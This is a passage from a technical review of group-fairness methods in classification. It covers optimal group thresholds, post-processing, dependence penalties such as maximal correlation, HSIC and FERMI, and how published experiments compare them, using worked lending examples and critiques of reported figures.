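If each score is the applicant's true probability of repaying, a lender that wants demographic parity can find the best thresholds by comparing costs. Suppose A has the higher approval rate. The lender raises A's threshold above 0.5 to t_A and lowers B's to t_B. Refusing an applicant in A who scores t_A adds 2t_A − 1 expected errors, because the applicant would repay with probability t_A and default with probability 1 − t_A. Approving an applicant in B who scores t_B adds 1 − 2t_B. One decision also changes the approval rate of a small group more than that of a large one. At the optimum, narrowing the gap slightly must cost the same in either group, which gives

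t_A = ½ + c/(2q_A) and t_B = ½ − c/(2q_B),

where q_A and q_B are the groups' shares of all applicants and c sets how far the gap closes. With equal groups and c = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. If B makes up 5% of applicants and c = 0.01, B's threshold is again 0.4, but A's is only 0.505. Nearly all the adjustment falls on the minority.

For equal opportunity, an applicant who scores t counts towards the true positive rate only if they repay, which happens with probability t. The thresholds therefore become 1/(2 − c/r_A) and 1/(2 + c/r_B), where r_A is the share of all applicants who belong to A and would repay, and r_B is the corresponding share for B.

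Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derive rules of this kind from the Neyman-Pearson argument, which finds the best test for a given rate of false alarms. Their method, FairBayes, sets group thresholds to keep the fairness violation at a chosen level. According to *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), when scores have no ties, deterministic group thresholds are optimal for equal opportunity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates) as well as for demographic parity.

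*Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) handles tied scores by allowing randomisation for applicants exactly at the threshold. Agarwal and Deshpande show that at most one group needs this randomisation under demographic parity, equal opportunity or predictive equality between two groups, because there is always an optimal rule that places at least one group's threshold at the edge of a set of tied applicants.

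*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* uses the threshold formulas to estimate the best trade-off curve any classifier could reach. The method needs only each person's score and group. It estimates the thresholds from one part of the data and the resulting error and violation from another, and finds the value of c for a given violation by bisection. On Adult, with scores from a logistic regression, no competing method in the comparison did better than the estimated curve. A developer could use the curve to see how much accuracy a penalised model gives up unnecessarily, but only if the scores are close to the true probabilities. The curve is also calculated for classifiers that use each person's group, so a model without that information may be unable to reach it.

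### When the applicant's group is unknown

Post-processing can also work without knowing the applicant's group. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) trains a second model to estimate the probability that an applicant belongs to each group. For demographic parity, it then compares the applicant's score with the average of the group thresholds, weighted by these probabilities. If the thresholds are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, an applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to A faces a threshold of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

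Their algorithm, LinearPost, extends this idea to equalised odds and to decisions with more than two labels. It scores each possible label by adding the probability that the label is wrong to an adjustment that depends on the estimated group probabilities, then chooses the label with the lowest score. The adjustments are found by solving a linear programme. For equalised odds, the second model estimates the probability of each combination of group and outcome.

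Two labels can have equal costs, so LinearPost adds a tiny amount of random noise to break ties. Under demographic parity, the noise barely affects most decisions. Under equalised odds, the adjustment can greatly magnify the noise for the group whose outcomes the model predicts better, until that group's error rates match the other group's. The result resembles choosing at random between the strict and lenient thresholds.

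Xian and Zhao prove that LinearPost gives the most accurate fair classifier if both models give true probabilities. If only the repayment scores are wrong, the classifier still meets the fairness condition, and the extra error is at most twice the average absolute error of the scores. Scores that are wrong by 0.02 on average therefore add at most four percentage points of error. Errors in the group probabilities are more harmful because they also affect fairness, and the accuracy the classifier can lose grows as the permitted violation shrinks. The classifier can still be exactly fair if the group probabilities are right on average among people with the same scores and group probabilities, even when they are wrong for individuals.

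Later work applies similar rules more widely. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) adjusts thresholds for several protected attributes at once, using estimated probabilities of group membership. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies LinearPost to closed language models, which outsiders can't retrain.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* describes the optimal rule without assuming that scores never tie. The rule gives each label a value, picks the label with the highest, and randomises only to break ties. To make the problem easier to solve, the practical algorithms smooth this choice, so labels with nearly equal values also have some chance of being picked. If two labels differ in value by 0.01 and the smoothing parameter is also 0.01, the better label has a 73% chance. The paper develops one algorithm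 for use during training and another for post-processing, and proves that both approach the same optimal trade-off curve. With enough data and a flexible enough model, therefore, neither approach is inherently more accurate.

### Predictive parity

Some lenders may want approved applicants to repay at the same rate in every group, a requirement called predictive parity. Sufficiency adds the same requirement for refused applicants. Thresholding usually violates both, even if every score is the true probability of repayment. For example, if the approved applicants all score 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, they will repay at rates of 90% and 60%.

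In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) solve this problem exactly for scores that take finitely many values and are calibrated within each group. Calibration means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 repay. Benger and Ligett work out which repayment rates approved and refused applicants can have in each group, much as Hardt and colleagues do for error rates, and find the most accurate randomised rule that satisfies sufficiency.

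In general, no useful classifier can exactly satisfy all of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, so Jiang and Dobriban allow a small violation of each. Predictive parity involves a ratio of error rates, which a linear programme cannot handle directly, so they try a range of target repayment rates and solve a linear programme for each. On COMPAS and ACSIncome, their method approximately satisfied all three conditions while changing few decisions.

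### Three results that seem to disagree

Hardt and colleagues prove that post-processing is optimal when the score is the true probability of repaying given the applicant's features and group. In that case, some rule based only on the score, the group and chance satisfies equalised odds and is as accurate as any other classifier that does.

Any classifier that satisfies equalised odds can be turned into a randomised rule that uses only an applicant's score and group, without changing any error rate. For each applicant, the new rule picks a random person with the same score and group and applies the original classifier to that person's file. The error rates stay the same because people with the same score and group are equally likely to repay, whatever else is in their files. The same argument works for demographic parity and for any other condition that depends only on how decisions, groups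 and outcomes occur together.

In practice, scores are approximate, so the share of people whose estimated score exceeds a threshold can differ from the share whose true probability does. Let d be the largest such difference over all thresholds and all combinations of group and outcome. Hardt and colleagues show that the best post-processed classifier has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above the optimum. If d is 0.02, the extra error is at most 5.7 percentage points.

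Woodworth and colleagues show how badly post-processing can fail without good scores. In a case equivalent to one of their examples, half of all applicants would repay and half would default. Group A contains 95% of the repayers, and group B contains 95% of the defaulters. In both groups, 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters pass a credit check.

The most accurate classifier does not use the credit check. It approves all of A and refuses all of B, and misclassifies 5% of applicants. Its decisions depend only on group, so post-processing them can satisfy equalised odds only by giving everyone the same chance of approval, which misclassifies half of applicants. Approving everyone who passes the credit check also satisfies equalised odds, and misclassifies only 10%.

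Post-processing does much better if it starts from the true probabilities. In A, these are 99% for applicants who pass the check and 68% for those who fail. In B, they are 32% and 0.6%. Thresholds of 80% for A and 20% for B therefore approve exactly the applicants who pass.

Woodworth and colleagues also consider a model that may use only one feature. When trained to minimise squared error, it uses group membership and gives everyone in a group the same score, so post-processing cannot use the score to distinguish between people in the same group. If training has to satisfy equalised odds from the start, the model uses the credit check instead.

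| How the lender meets equalised odds | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| Adjust the hard labels of the most accurate classifier | 50% |
| Apply group thresholds to the true probabilities | 10% |
| Adjust the scores of the best one-feature model | 50% |
| Train a one-feature model under the fairness condition | 10% |

Few real models are limited to one feature, but Woodworth and colleagues prove a similar failure for linear models whose weights are limited in total size, a constraint that resembles ordinary regularisation. Xian and Zhao doubt that such failures are common. They cite experiments by Cruz and Hardt in which post-processing performed well with ordinary models. They also cite a proof by Globus-Harris and colleagues that post-processing matches constrained training if the scores are multicalibrated, meaning that they are right on average within each of many subgroups.

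In Theorem 7, Tang and Zhang compare post-processing that adjusts only hard labels with training under an equalised-odds constraint, allowing both methods to use chance and the applicant's group. They prove that adjusting labels is equivalent to constrained training with an additional restriction. Among people in the same group with the same original label, those who would repay and those who would default must have the same probability of approval.

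In the first worked example, the lender approves 20.6% of the refused applicants in A, at the same rate for repayers and defaulters. A model trained under the constraint can use these applicants' files to favour those more likely to repay, so it can do at least as well as post-processing, and does equally well if the files contain no further useful information. Tang and Zhang explain that this is consistent with the optimality proof of Hardt and colleagues, because a score contains information that the hard label lacks.

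Theorem 7 assumes that equalised odds holds exactly, that the trained classifier can randomise, and that the model is flexible enough to reproduce whatever post-processing would do. A model trained with a Rényi penalty normally allows some violation of equalised odds, makes deterministic decisions and doesn't take the applicant's group as an input, so the theorem does not show that such a penalty beats post-processing.

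These differences can reverse the ranking. Suppose each file in the first worked example contains a single yes-or-no feature, and the original classifier approves everyone with a "yes". A model that does not use the group can satisfy equalised odds exactly only by giving everyone the same probability of approval, even if it randomises. A deterministic rule can do so only by approving everyone or no one, even if it uses the group. The error is 50% in each case, compared with 26.2% for post-processing. With many features the difference may be much smaller, and if the lender accepts some violation, the theorem does not establish which method is more accurate.

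Woodworth and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal classifier under equalised odds is computationally intractable in general, so the constrained model that beats post-processing in theory may be infeasible to compute. For linear models, they propose a weaker condition, based only on variances and covariances, that makes training tractable. They also recommend combining the two approaches by training under an approximate fairness constraint, then using separate data to correct the remaining violation with random changes to the predictions.

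## Experiments comparing maximal correlation with other penalties

Baharlouei and colleagues tested whether maximal correlation makes a better penalty by training logistic regressions for demographic parity with three different penalties. These used the squared maximal correlation, Pearson correlation, and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC measures whether people with similar predictions also tend to have similar protected attributes, with similarity defined by a function called a kernel.

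The experiments used the p% ratio to measure fairness on Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, and on Bank, with marital status. Without a penalty, the ratio was 31% on Adult and 71% on Bank. The model with the Rényi penalty lost less accuracy than those with the Pearson and HSIC penalties at the same ratio, especially at high ratios. The Pearson and HSIC penalties usually could not raise the ratio beyond a certain limit, however large λ was.

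These results are curves from one split of each dataset. The only exact figures for a penalised model come from a neural network with 12 hidden units, trained on Adult. The Rényi penalty raised its p% ratio from 31.49% to 80.42% and lowered its accuracy from 85.33% to 83.34%. Baharlouei and colleagues did not train this network with any other penalty, so we cannot tell from these figures which penalty is best. They also report the starting ratio of 31.49% for logistic regression without gender. Two different models would rarely have the same ratio to two decimal places, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

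### Why nonlinear dependence cannot explain the result for two groups

Baharlouei and colleagues suggest that the rival penalties stall because they miss nonlinear dependence. But with two groups and a binary label, maximal correlation equals the absolute Pearson correlation, so there is no nonlinear dependence between label and group to miss. HSIC on the label is likewise a constant times the squared covariance of label and group, because a kernel can only distinguish the two values of each variable.

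The penalties can still behave differently if they act on different outputs of the model. The lender in the earlier example sees only whether an applicant is salaried or self-employed. Salaried applicants make up 80% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose training lowers the score of salaried applicants from 0.70 to 0.60 and raises the score of self-employed applicants from 0.20 to 0.35.

| Quantity that a penalty might use | Before | After |
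|---|---|---|
| Squared maximal correlation, from average soft scores | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Squared covariance of label and group (HSIC, up to a constant) | 0.0025 | 0.0006 |
| Covariance of group and distance from the boundary, in log-odds | 0.223 | 0.102 |
| Pearson correlation of group and soft score | 0.408 | 0.408 |

The Pearson correlation stays the same because the covariance and the spread of the scores shrink in proportion. In this example, penalising it therefore doesn't push the scores closer together until they are equal, which is one way a penalty could stall. The other three quantities fall, but at a threshold of 0.5 the lender still approves every salaried applicant and nobody else.

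The criticism about nonlinearity applies to Zafar and colleagues' covariance with distance from the boundary. But with two groups, the Rényi penalty also compares averages, in its case of the soft scores. The only nonlinear function it applies to the distance is the sigmoid that turns it into a score.

Maximal correlation cannot have a general advantage in this setting. Suppose training finds the global minimum of the loss plus λ times the squared gap in average scores. No other model with the same gap can have a lower loss, because its total would then be lower too. HSIC on the label is this penalty up to a constant, so no other penalty can beat it on training loss and the gap in average scores. If the Rényi penalty does better in an experiment, the reason must be the solver, the tuning, the step from scores to decisions, new data or a different measure of fairness.

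Measuring fairness by the p% ratio may well have helped maximal correlation on Adult and Bank. Both the ratio and maximal correlation count a given gap more heavily when approvals are rare, whereas HSIC on the label does not. Only about a quarter of people in Adult have high incomes, so maximal correlation has an advantage there when the test uses the ratio.

HSIC can detect nonlinear dependence. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only when the variables are independent. Baharlouei and colleagues accept this but warn that such kernels may require too much computation. The computation is modest on minibatches. According to *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, a kernel penalty takes on the order of B² operations for a batch of B people, or about a million for the batches of 1,024 it uses on Adult.

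### The same penalty with different solvers

Lowy et al. ran a larger comparison on Adult, again with logistic regression and gender as the sensitive attribute. They compared their FERMI algorithm with the methods of Baharlouei et al., Mary et al. and Zafar et al., a mutual information penalty, a kernel penalty and several others. Every method used the full training set at each step. FERMI had the best trade-off curve for demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity.

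It is puzzling that Lowy and colleagues' method outperforms Baharlouei and colleagues', because with two groups both penalise the squared maximal correlation. Lowy and colleagues attribute the difference to how they estimate the objective from data. However, when both methods use the full training set, their objectives are identical once λ is rescaled by q(1 − q), where q is one group's share of the people. The difference must therefore come from the step sizes, the number of iterations or the values of λ. A visible gap between two curves thus doesn't prove that one penalty is better. Lowy and colleagues also give no confidence intervals for Adult, because its test set is fixed.

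They found a related problem with the kernel density method of Mary and colleagues. With batches of 128, its training loss did not settle, while FERMI's did. Mary and colleagues had reported smooth training with batches of 200, so the outcome may depend on implementation details.

Two further tests used yes-or-no attributes. In one, a neural network had to recognise toxic comments without a higher false positive rate for comments about Muslims and Jews than for those about Christians. FERMI and the kernel penalty MinDiff performed about equally with batches of 128, but FERMI did better with batches of 16. The other test used Adult with 90% of the gender entries missing at random, a setting that suits FERMI's unbiased estimates. FERMI's performance fell little, while the other penalties barely beat a baseline that replaces randomly chosen predictions with the majority label.

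Lee and colleagues avoided the solver problem on Adult and COMPAS by reducing each dataset to a few categorical features, such as age in decades and years of education. This let them compute the best features for a given λ exactly from the eigenvectors of a matrix. Under equal opportunity, their method did better on Adult than adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict the group. Since adversarial training can fail to converge, the exact solution may account for some of that advantage.

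### A neural estimate of maximal correlation on Adult

The most recent comparison is in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, from December 2025. It proposes a penalty on the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between the two groups' score distributions. For densities p and q this is

−log( (∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²) ),

which is zero when the distributions are the same. The formula depends on the angle between p and q, regarded as vectors, and not on their lengths.

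The paper trains a network with three hidden layers on ten splits of Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, and changes only the penalty. One of the other penalties is distance covariance, which measures whether people whose predictions are far apart also differ in the attribute. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for accuracy. Both gaps are in percentage points.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Gap in approval rates | Gap in true positive rates |
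|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.63 ± 0.34 | 16.52 | 8.43 |
| Gap in average scores | 82.42 ± 0.39 | 1.29 | 20.15 |
| HSIC | 82.89 ± 0.23 | 2.66 | 18.47 |
| Mutual information | 81.81 ± 0.52 | 0.71 | 12.45 |
| Distance covariance | 82.31 ± 0.62 | 4.75 | 12.41 |
| Maximal correlation | 80.13 ± 1.35 | 3.82 | 6.82 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.31 ± 0.47 | 2.42 | 2.27 |

Maximal correlation gave the lowest and most variable accuracy. The simple penalty on the gap in average scores did better on both accuracy and demographic parity, but it more than doubled the gap in true positive rates, which maximal correlation slightly reduced. According to the paper, maximal correlation's weaker results come from the neural estimator, which makes training noisy and sensitive to its settings.

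This is a poor result for the neural estimator, but not for the algorithm of Baharlouei and colleagues, which computes the penalty exactly from average scores. The neural version measures the dependence between the group and the score itself. Removing that dependence is stricter than requiring demographic parity at one threshold, and can reduce accuracy more.

The tuning may also have been unequal. The paper says it tuned every penalty by the same procedure, but it lists 15 weights for Cauchy-Schwarz, from 0.000001 to 150, and none for maximal correlation. Each method appears at only one setting, so the table compares single points rather than trade-off curves.

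The paper's figures also contradict each other. It recommends a kernel width of 10 and says the main experiments used a moderate width such as this. But when it varies the width on Adult, a width of 10 leaves a 20.27-point gap in approval rates, which is larger than the gap with no penalty and far from the 2.42 points in the main results. For a width of 1, accuracy is 84.7% in one table and 24.8% in another, although the descriptions of the two tests appear to match. The paper's ranking of the penalties is weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

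### Several groups and several labels

Maximal correlation has a clearer advantage when the protected attribute takes more than two values. Suppose a lender has four equally large groups of applicants and approves 50% of white men, 30% of white women, 30% of non-white men and 50% of non-white women. Men and women both have an approval rate of 40%, and so do white and non-white applicants, so separate Pearson penalties for sex and race are zero. If the groups are numbered from 1 to 4 in the order given, the Pearson correlation between that number and approval is also zero, but the maximal correlation between group and approval is 0.20.

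Baharlouei and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They used gender and race together on Adult, and gender and marital status together on German Credit. On both datasets, the Pearson and HSIC penalties could not reduce the demographic parity violation below a certain level, while the Rényi penalty could. Nonlinear dependence is a plausible explanation here.

A developer can repair the simpler penalties, however, by penalising the covariance of the label with a separate yes-or-no indicator for each group, or by using HSIC with a kernel that treats any two different groups as equally dissimilar. Baharlouei and colleagues do not say how they coded the groups or which kernel they chose, so their curves may reflect a weakness in one coding rather than in the methods.

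Even with this kernel, HSIC gives small groups less weight than maximal correlation does, and maximal correlation is already a weak penalty for small minorities. For a yes-or-no label, let q_r be the share of people in group r, a_r that group's approval rate and p the overall approval rate. HSIC is then proportional to Σ q_r²(a_r − p)², whereas ρ² is Σ q_r(a_r − p)² divided by p(1 − p). Of the two classifiers described earlier with the same ρ², the first approved far fewer of a 4% minority, and the second had a smaller gap between two large groups. HSIC is about eight times larger for the second classifier, although its demographic parity violation is less than half as large.

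The fairness axis of the German Credit curve shows the inverse of the violation, so an improvement from 0.02 to 0.01 looks ten times as large as one from 0.20 to 0.10. The test set has only 200 people, divided among several groups, which is too few to measure such small violations reliably.

With three or more labels and three or more groups, chi-squared dependence and squared maximal correlation are no longer the same. Lowy and colleagues tested this case on Communities and Crime. They labelled communities as high, medium or low crime and trained a linear model with between one and 18 yes-or-no protected attributes. At the same level of fairness violation, FERMI had the lowest test error, and its advantage grew with the number of attributes. Mary and colleagues' method, which also penalises chi-squared dependence, did better than Baharlouei and colleagues' method and one by Cho and colleagues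 based on kernel density estimates. Lowy and colleagues believe this reflects the strength of chi-squared dependence as a penalty.

That may be so, but with three labels χ² is at most twice ρ², and the methods also differ in how they estimate and minimise their penalties. The data are also sparse, since eleven attributes have 2,048 possible combinations and the dataset has only 1,994 communities. Three attributes have only eight combinations, but Lowy and colleagues report that the largest group is over 100 times the size of the smallest, so the smallest must contain fewer than 20 communities. A rate measured on 20 cases can have a standard error of 0.11, which is much larger than the violation of 0.02 at which some of the comparisons are made.

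Lowy and colleagues also ran an experiment with ten labels that did not concern fairness. They coloured 60,000 handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour, trained a network on them, and tested it on black-and-white digits. A network that relies on colour fails this test, so they treated colour as the protected attribute. The test error was about 80% without a penalty and about 30% with FERMI, the best result among the four penalties they tried. With batches of 64, FERMI beat the other penalties by more than 20 points. They attribute this to bias in the other methods' minibatch estimates, which is again a difference in estimation rather than in the measure of dependence. Because colour identifies the digit in the training data, predictions fully independent of colour would be no better than guesses, so the penalty can help only if it leaves some dependence.

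### Continuous attributes

The choice of dependence measure should matter most when both the prediction and the attribute are continuous, because many kinds of dependence are then possible. Lee and colleagues compared a Soft-HGR penalty, the relaxed form of maximal correlation described earlier, with a penalty using Mary and colleagues' kernel estimate of chi-squared dependence. They used the Communities and Crime dataset and kept the variables continuous. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on 1,794 communities to predict each community's crime rate, and tested it on 200. The protected attribute was the percentage of black residents.

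Lee and colleagues wanted predictions that were independent of the attribute among communities with the same true crime rate. They acknowledge that which penalty performed better depended on how they measured the remaining dependence. Soft-HGR was no better than the chi-squared penalty by Mary and colleagues' own kernel-based estimate, but modestly better by a nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information. The test set also had only 200 communities, so these estimates may be imprecise.

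The two methods differed more clearly in speed. Soft-HGR ran about five times faster, because the kernel method has to estimate densities over a grid of points. Lee and colleagues also took a network trained without any penalty and gave each method only ten communities with a known attribute and five more training steps. Soft-HGR did better on both measures of dependence, and the kernel method's chi-squared penalty left the network with a much larger prediction error than it had before those steps. Ten communities are too few to estimate a density well, so this is probably the hardest setting for a kernel method.

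Grari and colleagues (2019) use one training objective that can take a Pearson, mutual information, chi-squared or maximal correlation penalty. This is a good design because the penalty can be changed on its own. They report that their neural versions of the chi-squared and maximal correlation penalties significantly improve on earlier work, on both artificial and real data. Their measures of fairness include the kernel estimate of maximal correlation and another based on random projections. Both are approximations, so a low value does not guarantee independence.

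Other researchers have moved away from penalising a measure of dependence. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, remove information about the attribute from the data before they train the final model. Their method has four steps:

1. Represent each person by features derived from a kernel, which can capture nonlinear patterns.
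2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the protected attribute from these features.
3. Project the features so that the direction used by this regression carries no information.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then train any kernel-based model on what remains.

Störck and colleagues report that their method matches or outperforms other recent methods on several datasets. The number of repetitions replaces λ, and a developer can apply the method without first choosing a fairness measure. They also discuss other measures for continuous attributes, including a family of indicators, inspired by properties of maximal correlation, that Giuliani and colleagues proposed in 2023.

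Because each regression predicts the attribute's own value, the projection can miss the same kind of dependence as the single-network adversary described earlier. If the only feature shows whether an applicant is middle-aged, and the average age of the young and old applicants together equals that of the middle-aged, the regression detects no dependence and the projection removes nothing. A model could then still approve only middle-aged applicants.

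## Experiments comparing the penalties with post-processing

In theory, post-processing is optimal when the scores it uses are the true probabilities, and it can fail badly when they are not. Only experiments can show which case is closer to practice, and the published results conflict.

### Where the penalties won

Baharlouei and colleagues ran the first comparison on the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute and equal opportunity as the fairness condition. They trained logistic regressions with λ between 0 and 1,000 and compared the trade-off curve with those of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing and three other training methods. For a given difference in true positive rates, the Rényi penalty gave the highest accuracy. They published this result only as a graph, without giving the differences in accuracy as numbers.

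They suggest that post-processing did worse because it changes decisions without changing the model, which leaves it fewer classifiers to choose from than a method that optimises accuracy and fairness together. This is a good explanation if post-processing received only hard labels, but they do not say whether it did, and using scores instead can lower the error. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants per group, adjusting hard labels for equal opportunity gave an error of 24.1%. With scores, the lender could apply A's strict threshold to a third of A and the medium one to the rest, which raises A's true positive rate to 0.8 and gives an error of 23.3%.

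A rough calculation suggests that equal opportunity should reduce accuracy very little on Adult. About a third of the people in the dataset are women, and about 11% of those women have high incomes, so high-income women make up roughly 4% of the dataset. If their true positive rate is ten points below the men's, a lower threshold for women would close the gap by correctly labelling another 0.4% of people. Even if it also mislabelled two women for each one it corrected, accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. If the penalty was more accurate than post-processing by much more than that, the post-processing in the comparison was probably weak.

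Usual practice suggests that the penalised model made deterministic decisions. In the later f-FERM experiments, Baharlouei and colleagues state that the predicted label is the one with the highest score. The model's inputs are less clear. They mention an unpenalised logistic regression in which only three features had larger weights than gender, but they do not say whether the penalised model also used gender. If it did, both methods needed the applicant's gender at the time of the decision.

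Lowy and colleagues ran a wider comparison with FERMI on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, under demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. They also used logistic regression, with λ between 0 and 10,000. They report that FERMI's trade-off curve beat Hardt and colleagues' method in all nine cases. These results, too, appear only as graphs. For German Credit and COMPAS, they averaged results over ten random train-test splits and gave confidence intervals for accuracy but not for the fairness violation.

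As explained earlier, FERMI's lead over Baharlouei and colleagues' algorithm on Adult must come from step sizes or similar settings. Some of its lead over post-processing may also come from these settings, since post-processing depends on how well the original model was trained. Lowy and colleagues leave the reasons for FERMI's advantage to future research.

### A baseline that replaces decisions at random

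Lowy and colleagues also included a naive baseline, which replaces each decision with the majority label with probability p. It is a crude form of randomised post-processing that uses neither the score nor the protected attribute. On Adult the majority label is "low income". If the original model has error e and violation v, and a share m of people have high incomes, the baseline has

error (1 − p)e + pm and violation (1 − p)v.

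The violation formula holds for all three fairness conditions because every group's rate of positive labels shrinks by the same factor. If accuracy starts at 85% and a quarter of people have high incomes, removing each tenth of the violation lowers accuracy by one percentage point. A fairness method is useful only if it loses less accuracy than this for the same reduction in violation.

With minibatches of one person, FERMI beat the baseline, but the penalties of Baharlouei and colleagues, Mary and colleagues, and Cho and colleagues did not. With batches of four, FERMI almost matched its results on the full dataset. Lowy and colleagues take these results as confirmation of their theorem that FERMI converges with any batch size.

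The formula for chi-squared dependence shows why such a small batch is fatal. Suppose the batch contains one applicant from group A, with soft scores F₁ for approval and F₀ for refusal. The estimated probability of label i is Fᵢ, the estimated share of group A is 1, and the estimated joint probability is also Fᵢ. The penalty is then

F₁²/F₁ + F₀²/F₀ − 1 = F₁ + F₀ − 1 = 0,

whatever the scores are. Training ignores fairness completely, and raising λ changes nothing. Using the true group shares from the full dataset does not help, because the estimate is then a constant and still has no gradient.

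The test therefore supports FERMI over penalties computed from tiny batches, which Baharlouei and colleagues did not design their algorithm for. Lowy and colleagues did not include Hardt and colleagues' method in the small-batch comparison, so it provides no evidence against proper post-processing. With post-processing, a developer can train an ordinary model with batches of any size, because the average loss on a batch is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the whole dataset, and then choose the thresholds from the whole dataset.

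### Figures from a neural network

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* gives exact figures for post-processing on Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, which can be compared with those for its neural maximal-correlation penalty. The "naive" columns in the table below show the accuracy that random replacement would reach with the same gap, starting from the unpenalised network's 85.63% accuracy and assuming that a quarter of people have high incomes. Gaps are in percentage points.

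| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap in true positive rates | Naive accuracy at that gap (%) | Gap in approval rates | Naive accuracy at that gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal correlation | 80.1 | 6.8 | 83.6 | 3.8 | 77.5 |
| Post-processing | 80.3 | 2.1 | 77.7 | 5.8 | 78.7 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.3 | 77.9 | 2.4 | 76.6 |

The maximal-correlation penalty and post-processing were about equally accurate. Post-processing left a smaller gap in true positive rates, while the penalty left a smaller gap in approval rates. Judged by true positive rates alone, the penalty did worse than random replacement. This matters less because the penalty aims to make the score independent of group, not to achieve equal opportunity.

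The paper concludes that post-processing loses too much accuracy, but a simpler version would have done better if the aim were only to equalise true positive rates. The unpenalised network had a gap of 8.4 points, which a developer could close in expectation by withdrawing positive labels at random from the favoured group. At most 8.4% of people with high incomes would then lose a correct label. They make up a quarter of everyone, so accuracy would fall by at most 2.1 points, to no lower than 83.5%. This is slightly better than the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's 83.3%, although the simpler method would reduce the gap in approval rates less. The post-processing method in the table is designed for equalised odds, so it also has to match false positive rates, which the gap in true positive rates does not measure.

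The earlier doubts about this paper's figures for Adult apply here too.

### Lower violation but not the lowest error

Tang and Zhang compared five methods under equalised odds, all with logistic regression:

- Hardt and colleagues' randomised post-processing.
- Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint.
- The reductions method of Alekh Agarwal and colleagues (2018), which turns fair training into a series of ordinary training problems with different costs for each error.
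- A method by Rezaei and colleagues that minimises the worst-case log loss.
- Baharlouei and colleagues' Rényi penalty.

The experiments used the Adult dataset, once with gender and once with race as the protected attribute, and the Bank, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. Post-processing had the lowest violation of equalised odds, but not the lowest test error. Tang and Zhang expected the low violation because of their theorem on deterministic classifiers.

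This result is compatible with either side of the dispute. Each method was trained to keep the violation within 0.01 where it could, and those that could not ended at different levels of fairness. A method with a lower violation and another with a lower error may lie on the same trade-off curve. The measure of violation is also unusual because its formula, as written, counts each pair of groups in both orders. With two groups, this makes it twice the measure used by Cruz and Hardt.

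Tang and Zhang also compared the Rényi penalty with a randomised classifier on 500 artificial cases, and repeated the experiment ten times. The data follow case 2 of the earlier equalised-odds example, in which salaried applicants are the better risks in group A but the worse risks in group B. The randomised classifier came from the reductions method, which is also a training method rather than post-processing. They tuned the Rényi penalty to make the fairness violation as small as possible.

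| Classifier | Accuracy | Equalised odds violation |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.71 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Rényi penalty, deterministic | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.04 |
| Reductions, randomised | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |

The randomised classifier had less than a tenth of the violation at almost the same accuracy. Part of the difference arises because logistic regression is a simple model. A violation of 1.00 means that the unpenalised model approved everyone in A and no one in B, so it must have used the group as an input. Suppose the penalised model also gives one weight to the group and one to being salaried. A positive weight on being salaried makes repayers score higher than defaulters in A, but lower in B. A negative weight does the reverse. The equalised-odds penalty is therefore zero only when both weights are zero, which gives everyone the same score.

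Half of all applicants in this example repay, so the best common score is 0.5, which is also the usual threshold. A large λ pushes all scores towards this threshold, where tiny differences decide who gets a loan. The penalty on soft scores can then be almost zero while the hard labels remain very unequal.

A more flexible deterministic model would beat the penalised logistic regression on both measures. Approving salaried applicants in A and self-employed applicants in B gives 65% accuracy and a violation of 0.20. Logistic regression can represent that rule only if the developer adds an interaction between group and employment. Randomisation still has an advantage in this example, but a smaller one than the table shows.

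### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt designed their study to fix two flaws in earlier comparisons, which tested methods at different levels of fairness and with different underlying models. To compare methods at the same level of fairness, they wrote a linear programme that finds the most accurate post-processing when the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates may each differ by up to r. Exact equality is the special case r = 0.

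The earlier example with 1,000 applicants per group shows how much the choice of r matters. If the lender adjusts only hard labels, the lowest average errors are:

| Allowed difference r | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.2% |
| 0.05 | 25.0% |
| 0.10 | 24.2% |
| 0.20 | 22.5% |

A penalised model with a violation of 0.05 and an error of 25.5% would have a lower error than exact post-processing, but a higher error than post-processing with the same violation. At r = 0.05, the lender approves one in six of the applicants in A whom the classifier refused, and does not change the decisions for B.

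Relaxing the condition can also remove the need for randomisation. In an example by Cruz and Hardt with scores and r = 0.05, the best solution is deterministic. The post-processing that does well in their study may therefore amount to a separate fixed threshold for each group.

Unprocessing deals with the second flaw. It takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

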